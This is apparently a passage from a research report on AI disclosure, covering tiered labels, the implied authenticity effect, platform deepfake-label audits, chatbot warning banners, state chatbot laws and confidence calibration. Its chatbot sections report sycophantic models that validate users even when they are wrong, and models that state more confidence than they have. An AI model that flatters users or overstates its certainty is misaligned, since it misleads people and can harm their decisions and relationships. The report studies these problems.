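The publisher labels an article "mostly human" if AI's share is below 25%, "mixed" from 25% to 50%, and "mostly AI" above 50%.

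| Measure | Calculation | AI share | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | Mostly AI |
| Tasks | 1 of 3 (research, drafting, rewriting) | 33% | Mixed |
| Time | 2 of 480 minutes | 0.4% | Mostly human |

The same article can truthfully carry any of the three labels, depending on the measure used. The result of each measure is also easy to change. If the publisher divides the work into five stages, as the task-based timeline does, and AI did one of them, AI's share of the tasks falls to 20% and the article becomes "mostly human". If the editor changed at least one word in 40 of 50 sentences, AI wrote only 20% of the sentences unaided.

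Time is the least useful measure, because AI works so fast that almost everything would count as human. Counting words is easiest, but the count is a poor guide to reliability. The reporter did all the research here, so the facts may be sound even though most of the wording is the AI's. In the speech where someone used AI to change "will" to "won't", AI's share might be only 0.1% of the words, even though the change reversed the meaning of a sentence.

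The EU's "generated" and "modified" icons, which don't use percentages, would also fit this article badly, because AI drafted it and a person rewrote it. A sentence would describe it better: "A reporter researched this article, AI wrote the first draft and an editor rewrote it." It requires no calculation, and readers can decide which part matters to them.

### Does the task matter more than the amount?

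In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it is to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks. Respondents rated each task three times, once with no mention of human involvement, once with high human involvement and once with low.

The amount of human involvement affected ratings, but the kind of task affected them more. Compared with the version that didn't mention human involvement, ratings were 0.49 points higher when AI did most of the work under loose supervision and 0.44 points lower when the researcher did most of the work and checked the AI closely, a gap of 0.93 points between the two. Creating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and finding relevant literature 2.46, a gap of 1.56 points.

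Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore propose tiers based on tasks. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, such as proposing hypotheses, recommended for those from 2.5 up to 3.5, such as writing code, and optional for the rest, such as polishing text. This avoids having to measure a share, but it ignores the effect of human involvement that their own survey found. Translating a paper scores 3.31, which puts it in the recommended tier. If AI did most of the translation with little checking, the expected score would be about

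3.31 + 0.49 = 3.80,

which is high enough for the mandatory tier. The proposal may still be more practical. An author can easily state whether AI translated a paper, whereas "little checking" is a matter of opinion.

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers considered disclosure necessary more often than writers did. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers felt more need for disclosure, while writers felt less.

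Authors also don't always describe their own AI use carefully. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement in 95 papers submitted to one conference. In the statement, which a detection program flagged as AI-generated, the authors said they had used AI only to polish the language and had developed all the ideas themselves.

### Marking the part that AI changed

With images, a creator can mark the altered area directly. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built an experimental social media feed where people who post images can draw around the regions AI made, name the technique and explain its purpose. Viewers can inspect these records or blur the marked regions.

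Fifteen creators tried the system with the same three images about war. They had descriptions of how each image was made, but they differed greatly in how they recorded the AI's part.

| Image | Marked nearly all of it | Marked part of it | Marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airstrike that AI had generated entirely | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Graves in a photograph that AI had enhanced | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Marking was optional, so some creators may have skipped it to save effort. That doesn't explain why three people marked only part of a picture that AI had made from scratch. The creators also disagreed about the technique. Nine described the airstrike as a simulated scene and two as a visual enhancement, while one chose audio clean-up for a silent image. If a platform calculated AI's share from the marked area, the same picture could end up in any tier. Clearer instructions might help, and editing software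 that automatically recorded the changed area might too.

Detection software can't yet show how much of a work was made by AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios tested their system's detector on 400 images, and it identified 73% of the fully generated ones but only 35% of those partly edited with AI. Its score measures confidence that AI was involved, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that AI made 40% of the picture.

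A platform that relied on this detector could therefore check "fully AI" labels much better than "partly AI" ones. If creators declared nothing, about two-thirds of the partly edited images would appear with no label, including any in which the edit changed the important part.

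## What do people conclude when the label is faint or missing?

People who see AI labels on some posts tend to trust posts without labels slightly more, which is called the implied authenticity effect. The size of the effect and the kinds of posts that gain trust vary between experiments. This extra trust has little basis, because platforms leave many deepfakes unlabelled. In a 2026 audit, only a third of the deepfakes that researchers found through searches on risky topics had a label. Some labels are also so faint that viewers may treat the post as unlabelled, though apparently nobody has tested this directly.

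### Where the idea comes from

Someone who scrolls past several posts tagged "AI-generated" may then reach the mayor's untagged video. They may assume that the platform checked the video and found it real, when the platform missed it.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) described this inference in *The Implied Truth Effect*, a study of fact-check warnings on news headlines. They started with a Bayesian model, which works out how a rational reader should revise a belief in light of new evidence. For example, suppose a reader thinks that half of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers have examined 40% of them without making mistakes. If the checkers tag only false headlines, they tag 20. That leaves 80 untagged headlines, of which 50 are true, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to

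50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%.

The reasoning is sound if the reader is right about what share of the headlines the checkers examined, but people go wrong when they overestimate it. If the checkers had examined only 5%, the chance that an unlabeled headline is true would rise to just 51%.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 0.032, and untagged headlines gained 0.011. The gain was about the same for true and false headlines.

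The second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No headlines had stamps | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others had "FALSE" stamps | 36.2% |
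| Unstamped, while others had "FALSE" or "TRUE" stamps | 26.9% |

The researchers had told participants that an unstamped headline might be unchecked, but 38% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check. In the first experiment, which used a fainter tag, 21.5% of those asked thought so.

For tiered labels, this comparison suggests that a more striking top label makes everything without it look safer. But the second experiment made other changes besides the red stamp. Participants were asked about sharing instead of accuracy, saw stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines instead of half, and were told the rules beforehand.

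### Tests with AI labels

A fact-check warning marks a claim as false, so people can reasonably take its absence as a weak sign that a claim is true. A missing AI label could suggest that a picture is authentic, but it gives no information about whether the caption is true.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-made or altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, which read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

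The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the images that carried it by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much, with a plausible range from 0.014 to 0.100.

When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds of unlabelled image separately, authentic photographs gained 0.024 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while AI images gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The effect would be welcome if only real photographs benefited, but the study was too small to show that the two gains differed. Its participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled at using the internet.

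The researchers predicted that a "Misleading" label would increase trust in unlabelled posts more than an "AI-generated" label would. Knowing whether this is true would be useful for a scheme with both kinds of label, but their main analysis of unlabelled posts combined the two groups, so it could not test this.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 news-style posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

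The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not. The changes are approximate because they are calculated from the study's rounded results.

| Post | Change in the share who believed the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Down about 3 points |
| True claim, AI image | Down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | Up about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

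The labels made people doubt false claims with AI images, as intended, but also made them doubt true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average score on the study's measure, where 0 means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

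The gain for false claims with ordinary photographs is a particular problem. Better detection cannot fix it, because a real photograph with a false caption should not have an AI label. The video of a fake Duterte rally, made from footage of a protest in Serbia, could have benefited from this effect even if Meta had labelled every AI-made video correctly.

People may have assumed that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. In Koltermann's article *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026), Höltervennhoff suggests that the current focus on warning about AI may lead people to overlook other misinformation.

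Being suspicious of the labelling system didn't seem to protect people either. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% wrongly said they had noticed AI images without a label, yet they still relied on the labels.

The experiment may have encouraged this. Its instructions described the task as identifying posts with false claims, so participants who saw a label on some posts could easily have treated it as a clue. The researchers also wrote many of the true captions for AI images themselves, because they could not find enough real examples.

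*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint, reports similar problems in two larger experiments with 11,044 people in total. When only some of the AI images in a set of political news posts had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe or share posts with AI images, even when the claims were true.

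### Why the results differ

Not every study has found that unlabelled posts gain trust. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) tested whether labels on some AI-generated political images made people more likely to think that a human had made later, unlabelled ones. The overall effect was close to zero, which they attribute to two opposing reactions. The earlier labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic, but also made people more sceptical by reminding them that AI images were around.

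This could explain why Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear gain only for authentic photographs. Someone looking for signs of AI may notice strange hands or blurred lettering in an unlabelled fake, while a real photograph has no such faults. If so, viewers will be less protected from unlabelled fakes as AI images improve.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that Altay and Gilardi found no gain for unlabelled headlines in their experiments with AI labels. The difference may be because those experiments used text instead of images, since readers probably care more about where a photograph came from than where a headline did.

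Participants in the studies also answered different questions. Sanderson and colleagues asked who made an image, Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether an event happened, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked whether a written claim was true. A label could change the answer to one question and not the others. In *It Works When It Works*, labels strongly affected whether people thought a human had made an image but had no effect on whether they thought it was truthful. In the larger preprint, however, labels also reduced belief in the posts.

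What people conclude also depends on what they believe about the other posts. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Participants trusted a profile less when told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds mix human and AI posts, so a label or its absence probably means more there than on a site where everything has the same origin.

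The safest conclusion is that labels can slightly raise trust in unlabelled pictures. It is less certain whether they make unlabelled deepfakes more convincing. All these experiments were short, so they don't show whether people would stop trusting unlabelled posts after discovering that some were fake.

### How often labels are missing

In the most recent study of coverage, Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They used new accounts to search for 15 terms related to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake", and collected 10,722 posts. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500, and at least two of them judged each post against the European Commission's guidelines on deepfakes.

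The 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. The margin of error for that percentage is about 14 percentage points because there were so few deepfakes. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The true share of AI-made posts with labels could be lower. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts where the researchers found no clear signs of AI.

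The audit also tested whether platforms label content that is easy to identify as AI-made. The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen contained signals that software could read, such as metadata naming the tool. The researchers uploaded the files without declaring that they were AI-made and checked for labels 24 hours later.

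| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI labels in the main dataset that viewers could see directly |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | |

Overall, the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. They sometimes missed signals they should have been able to read. For example, TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the files from OpenAI's tools, although those files carried several kinds of signal. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. Someone who saves a deepfake from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove these signals without meaning to.

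Platforms probably label real deepfakes less often than test uploads. The maker of a deepfake can deliberately remove the signals, and has reasons not to declare the AI use, which are covered in a later section. This may be why the platforms labelled most of the test files but only a third of the deepfakes in the risk-related searches.

These results cover only a few weeks, and the upload test used only one account on each platform. Since then, X has presented its more detailed labels. The EU also set a deadline of early December 2026 for AI tools already on the market to start adding machine-readable marks, so more files may now carry signals that platforms can detect.

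Earlier audits suggest that coverage has been improving. In October 2025 the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Its next audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 posts in early 2026. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram labelled only 14% of its share. The large apparent improvement to 14 of 17 uploads is uncertain because the two tests used different AI tools and Instagram's result in the later one rests on very few files.

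An audit of this kind can't count the deepfakes that platforms have already removed, but it does measure what viewers are left with.

### What a missing label should tell viewers

The audit's figures show how little a viewer can learn from a missing label. Among the 400 posts from risk-related searches, the chance that a random post was a deepfake was

43 ÷ 400 = 10.8%.

If the platforms had labelled only deepfakes, 386 posts would have had no label, and 29 of them would have been deepfakes. The chance that an unlabelled post was a deepfake would then be

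29 ÷ 386 = 7.5%.

A missing label should therefore make viewers only slightly less suspicious. In practice it should reassure them even less, because platforms also label AI content that is not a deepfake. About 9% of all posts from risk-related searches had an AI label. At that rate, 364 of the 400 posts would be unlabelled, and the chance that an unlabelled post is a deepfake would be 8.0%.

A missing label would be informative if platforms labelled far more deepfakes. If they labelled 90% of the deepfakes and nothing else, only about 1.2% of the unlabelled posts would be deepfakes. But viewers can't tell what share of deepfakes is labelled, and a platform that advertises its labels may lead them to overestimate it.

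The share of fakes that are labeled also determines whether labels reduce belief in fakes overall. Labels lower belief in labeled fakes but may raise it in unlabeled ones. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that warnings would increase the average belief in false headlines, and their spread, if fact-checkers tagged fewer than about a third of them.

The German study implies a lower threshold for AI images. If an "AI-generated" label lowers belief by 0.27 standard deviations and every unlabelled fake gains 0.057, the two effects cancel out when the share of fakes with a label is

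0.057 ÷ (0.057 + 0.27) = 17%.

At the audit's 33%, the average belief in fakes would fall by about 0.05 standard deviations. This estimate is rough. Half the fakes in the German study had labels, and the gain for unlabelled fakes may have been smaller than the average used here, or zero. The calculation also leaves out real photographs with false captions.

Averages over all fakes can also hide when the harm occurs. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email showing that Facebook took more than three days to add a warning after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, the story could seem more credible because other stories carried warnings. The mayor's video could gain credibility in the same way before a reviewer reached it.

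Labelling authentic content might help. In the fact-check experiment, adding "TRUE" stamps removed the advantage of unstamped false headlines, because people could see that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. A "human-made" label might do the same for AI, though Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest this only as an idea for future research. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos whose metadata confirms it.

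Honest people whose posts lack such a label are at a disadvantage. When some headlines had "TRUE" stamps, willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from about 41% to 35%. On a platform with "human-made" labels, viewers could doubt a genuine video of a flood that has no label because the witness's phone did not record the right metadata. A real photograph with a false caption could also qualify for the label, which would make the caption more believable.

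### Does a faint label count as a label?

The lowest tier of a tiered scheme may also be so faint that many viewers never see it. In the audit, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description. Those posts would look unlabelled to most people scrolling past.

If a platform labelled 33 of every 100 deepfakes and viewers could see 60% of its labels directly, as on Instagram, casual viewers would see labels on only about 20 of the 100. On the German study's figures, this would reduce the average fall in belief from 0.05 standard deviations to almost nothing, about 0.01. The 13 deepfakes with hidden labels would count as labelled in the platform's statistics but might gain trust as if they were unlabelled.

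Earlier evidence suggests that people miss such labels. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found in 2025 that disclosures on TikTok were often buried in long lists of hashtags. *Signals of Provenance* (2025), an interview study, found that both sighted people and blind or low-vision people had trouble finding labels in descriptions. Blind and low-vision participants often missed single-line labels that sighted people liked for their simplicity, partly because the pages were hard to navigate with a screen reader. One participant on a phone had difficulty with a label that kept rotating out of view.

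The same tier of label may inform viewers who see it clearly but falsely reassure those who find it too faint to notice. People with poor eyesight could miss the label, and they may also find it harder to spot a fake.

Viewers who notice a faint label might treat it like any other AI label and believe the post a little less. If they know that the platform also has a stronger label, they might instead take the faint one as a sign that the platform checked the post and found nothing serious. A small tag on the mayor's video could then reassure them more than no tag would.

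None of these experiments tested that possibility. Each participant who saw AI labels saw only one design, so nobody had to interpret a faint label beside a strong one. The fact-check study tested a subtle tag and a bold stamp in separate experiments with different people. Researchers could test this by showing everyone a strong label on some fakes and giving the remaining fakes either a faint label or none. If people believed those remaining fakes equally in both cases, that would suggest the faint label had no effect.

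Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms avoid different labels for different kinds of AI images. Most people in their focus groups wanted a label on every AI image, because they expected problems if only some were labeled. Some proposed separate wording for edited images, though one participant worried this would make the system too complicated.

Until somebody tests faint labels, a platform estimating how many fakes it has disclosed would be safer not counting those whose labels viewers must click to find. It could still use a small tag for its lowest tier if the tag is on the post itself and the platform has checked that most people see it.

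## Do warnings on chatbots, and warnings that models write, convey degrees of risk?

People can learn from a label on a post that AI was involved, which they may not have known. Chatbot users usually know that already and need to know how far to trust a particular answer. A fixed notice in the interface can't help with that, because it is the same for every answer. In a 2026 experiment, stronger notices slightly lowered trust in a flattering chatbot but did not measurably weaken its influence. Model-written warnings (cautions, hedges or disclaimers that an AI model composes) can vary with the question. Readers respond to such differences, but models tend to be overconfident, so an answer without a hedge may still be wrong.

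Suppose someone has watched the mayor's video and asks a chatbot whether boiling will make the tap water safe. A notice under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes would also have appeared if they had asked for a limerick. The model's answer could include a warning that boiling kills germs but doesn't remove lead, so whether it makes the water safe depends on what is in it.

### Three banners on a flattering chatbot

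Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill, cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering model also made participants less willing to make up after a quarrel and more convinced that they were right.

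*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from the influence of sycophantic AI. The final sample was 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each participant discussed the dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

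One group saw no banner. The other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery banner stated that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The harm banner had the same text as the flattery banner and added that this behaviour damages people's relationships and well-being.

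The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Basic banner | Flattery banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
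| Rating of its answers | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure, probably because participants already knew they were talking to AI. The other two banners lowered trust, but by less than the conventional threshold for a small effect. Neither clearly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

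The results are more conclusive for people's willingness to make amends than for their belief that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter. The harm banner's plausible effect on willingness to make amends ranged from −0.12 to +0.09, which rules out a worthwhile improvement. Its plausible effect on belief in being right ranged from −0.20 to +0.02, so a small but worthwhile reduction is still possible.

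The three banners worked more like two tiers than three. Adding a statement of harm to the flattery warning lowered people's ratings of the answers but didn't lower their trust any further. Each person saw at most one banner, and the chatbot was equally flattering in every group, so the experiment can't show whether people could use the banners to tell a flattering chatbot from a more honest one.

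Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between trust and influence. One is that a warning changes how people consciously judge a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. This fits the data well, because no banner made people feel less understood. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery changed people's behaviour even when they recognised it was insincere.

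General warnings may also have little effect because they don't seem personal. People readily accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A warning that the model writes about the specific conversation might work better. For instance, the model could point out that the user had described only one side of a quarrel.

The last explanation is that a warning makes people feel they understand how the chatbot works, so they rely on it more. The results show little sign of this, since people's belief that they were in the right fell slightly, if it changed at all, with each of the three banners. But greater reliance could still have cancelled out part of any benefit.

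The researchers conclude that developers should also change how models behave, for example by having them ask questions or offer several perspectives before taking the user's side.

### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the familiar notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is as weak as a warning about flattery. It could work better, because users can sometimes check for factual mistakes, whereas flattery concerns how they see themselves.

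There is some evidence that they do. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. They also asked them to estimate, from photographs, the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was good or bad at random, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

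One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a fixed disclaimer encouraging them to check it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain of. The last group got guidance that didn't state the answer directly.

The changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a notice lowers both rates to 70%, the user accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The notice prevents 4 mistakes, but the user also rejects 16 more right answers.

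The disclaimer was the only change that helped people choose better between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. Perhaps this is because people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but can't count the beans hidden inside a jar. If so, a notice that tells people to check will help most when checking is possible. It would help someone asking about tap water, who could look at the water company's website, more than someone asking what a friend meant by a text message.

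A disclaimer can also make a chatbot look more trustworthy. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which 52 people rated advice about finance, medicine and AI-generated information. They generally trusted the advice even when it carried a disclaimer, and some took the disclaimer on AI-generated information as a sign that the system was honest about itself. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is. The two stronger banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lowered trust, so people may react differently to a warning about a specific fault than to a modest general statement.

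### Reminder laws in California and New York

Both states regulate companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The states' reminder rules depend on who the user is and how long the conversation lasts.

| Rule | Who must see it | When | Message | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human | In force since 5 November 2025 |
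| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are under 18 | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | In force since 1 January 2026, but a later law deletes it |
| California, SB 1119 | Users under 18 | Periodically during long conversations | The user is interacting with AI | Starts on 1 July 2027 |

The New York wording comes from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's first law, set out in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), also requires a notice for users of any age if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. People injured by a violation can sue.

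On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which removes California's three-hour reminder (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The law sets no separate date for the removal, but most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. The reminder will therefore probably end on 1 January 2027, six months before the new notices become compulsory.

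The new law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Under the default limits, a child would never chat long enough to see a three-hour reminder.

None of these reminders varies with risk. Someone planning a holiday with a companion chatbot gets the same notice as someone who has fallen in love with it. The reminders are meant instead to interrupt the conversation, which the New York legislator Alex Bores argues can interrupt a growing emotional attachment (Gothamist, *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*).

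The basic banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had almost the same message as New York's notice, and it changed nothing they measured. This is only weak evidence against the reminders, because the banner stayed in one place and didn't interrupt, and the experiment covered one short conversation rather than an attachment that grows over months. Repetition may be a bigger problem. Someone who chats for half an hour every evening would see New York's opening notice about 30 times a month but would never see the three-hour one.

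California's laws contain other measures that become stronger as the danger rises. An operator's safety protocol must include a notice that refers users of any age to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, if the operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent or offer the child a direct connection to a helpline. These steps resemble tiers because they depend on what the user writes, but they respond to danger to the user rather than to the chance that an answer is wrong.

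Both states are also starting to regulate the flattery itself. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent excessive praise of children. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors from 1 January 2027 and leaves the existing reminders in place. This approach can work even if a child ignores a banner, but it requires distinguishing flattery from ordinary encouragement. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst interviewed in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, considers New York's prohibitions broadly worded and somewhat undefined.

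### When do "low", "medium" and "high" carry information?

A hypothetical chatbot marks each answer as having a low, medium or high risk of error. It gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 (10%) are wrong. The table shows three ways those errors could be distributed across the three risk levels.

| Mark on the answer | Useful marks | Useless marks | Overconfident marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 12 of 600 wrong (2%) | 60 of 600 wrong (10%) | 81 of 900 wrong (9%) |
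| Medium risk | 36 of 300 wrong (12%) | 30 of 300 wrong (10%) | 12 of 80 wrong (15%) |
| High risk | 52 of 100 wrong (52%) | 10 of 100 wrong (10%) | 7 of 20 wrong (35%) |

The words correctly convey degrees of risk only if the error rate rises from "low" to "medium" to "high". The rate for "low" must therefore be below 10% and the rate for "high" above 10%. In the column of useless marks, every word has the same error rate, so a user learns nothing from the words, however carefully the provider chose them.

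The error rates must also match the definitions of the risk levels, which is called calibration. Suppose the provider defines low risk as an error rate under 5%, medium as 5% to 25% and high as more than 25%. The useful marks meet all three definitions. The overconfident marks are in the right order, but answers marked "low" are wrong 9% of the time, almost twice the 5% limit.

The difference matters to a user who has time to check only 100 answers. Checking 100 at random would find about 10 errors. With the useful marks, checking every high-risk answer would find 52. With the overconfident marks, checking every medium-risk and high-risk answer would find only 19, and the other 81 errors would be in answers the user had little reason to doubt.

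Besides being calibrated, the marks have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. If a chatbot got 10% of its answers wrong and gave every answer a 10% risk of error, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the marks wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

A low overall error rate can include a high rate on one subject. Suppose that 500 of the 600 low-risk answers in the column of useful marks are about geography, with 5 wrong, and the other 100 are about medicines, with 7 wrong. The overall error rate is still 2%, but someone who asks only about medicines would face a 7% error rate on answers marked "low risk", which breaks the provider's promise. Providers would need to test the marks separately for each subject where mistakes could be dangerous.

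*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a model assigned its own risk labels, it would probably label too many hard questions "low risk" and give needless warnings about easy ones. Moore also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates of their confidence.

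Older models did much worse when they had to put their confidence into words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that models seldom expressed uncertainty unless prompted, even when their answers were wrong. When asked to state their confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. The study tested models from early 2024 or before, so this figure shouldn't be applied to current ones.

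### What readers infer from an answer

Even a model with well-calibrated internal confidence can mislead readers if its wording doesn't reflect that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 people.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the model's answer and explanation without seeing these probabilities, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. In the researchers' illustrative example, the model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, while a reader of its explanation puts the chance at 95%.

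Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were. Longer explanations were no more accurate but made participants more confident, which is a reason to keep both answers and hedges short.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with language expressing low, medium or high confidence. Participants' estimates of the answers' accuracy varied with the wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

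This is the most direct evidence here that a model-written warning can convey degrees of risk. Three levels of wording were enough to help, even though people interpret probability words imprecisely. However, the researchers matched the wording to the models' internal probabilities, which they note tend to be more accurate than a model's statements about its confidence. A chatbot that adds "I'm not sure" when its training leads it to might not have the same effect.

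The questions were also much harder for the models than everyday questions. To get a wide range of confidence levels, the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would need its strongest warning less often, and it would be harder to limit that warning to the few wrong answers.

Participants estimated probabilities and did not have to act on the trivia answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that other experiments have found hedging can affect behaviour too. Links to sources are a poor substitute for a statement of confidence because, as the same paper notes, they may help people spot wrong answers but can also raise trust when the sources barely support the answer.

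Readers seem to take a plain answer as a confident one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on answers whether or not the model had expressed certainty. This resembles the implied authenticity effect. If a chatbot hedges some of its answers, users may assume it has no doubts about the rest, when it may be overconfident.

Training can make models hedge less. Developers train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Zhou and colleagues found that these people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on their choices may learn to leave out a warning that users need.

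### Marking the doubtful words

A chatbot can also show its confidence through the interface instead of stating it in the answer. Bo and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words GPT-4o was least certain of. Of the three changes they tested, highlighting had the least effect on whether people followed the advice, and it gave them a worse impression of the advice.

One problem is that the highlighting reflects the probability the model gave a word, which may have nothing to do with whether the statement is true. In "The jar holds roughly 400 chickpeas", the model could just as well have written "about" or "around", so "roughly" might be highlighted even though all three words mean the same. A wrong number would have no highlight if the model gave it a high probability.

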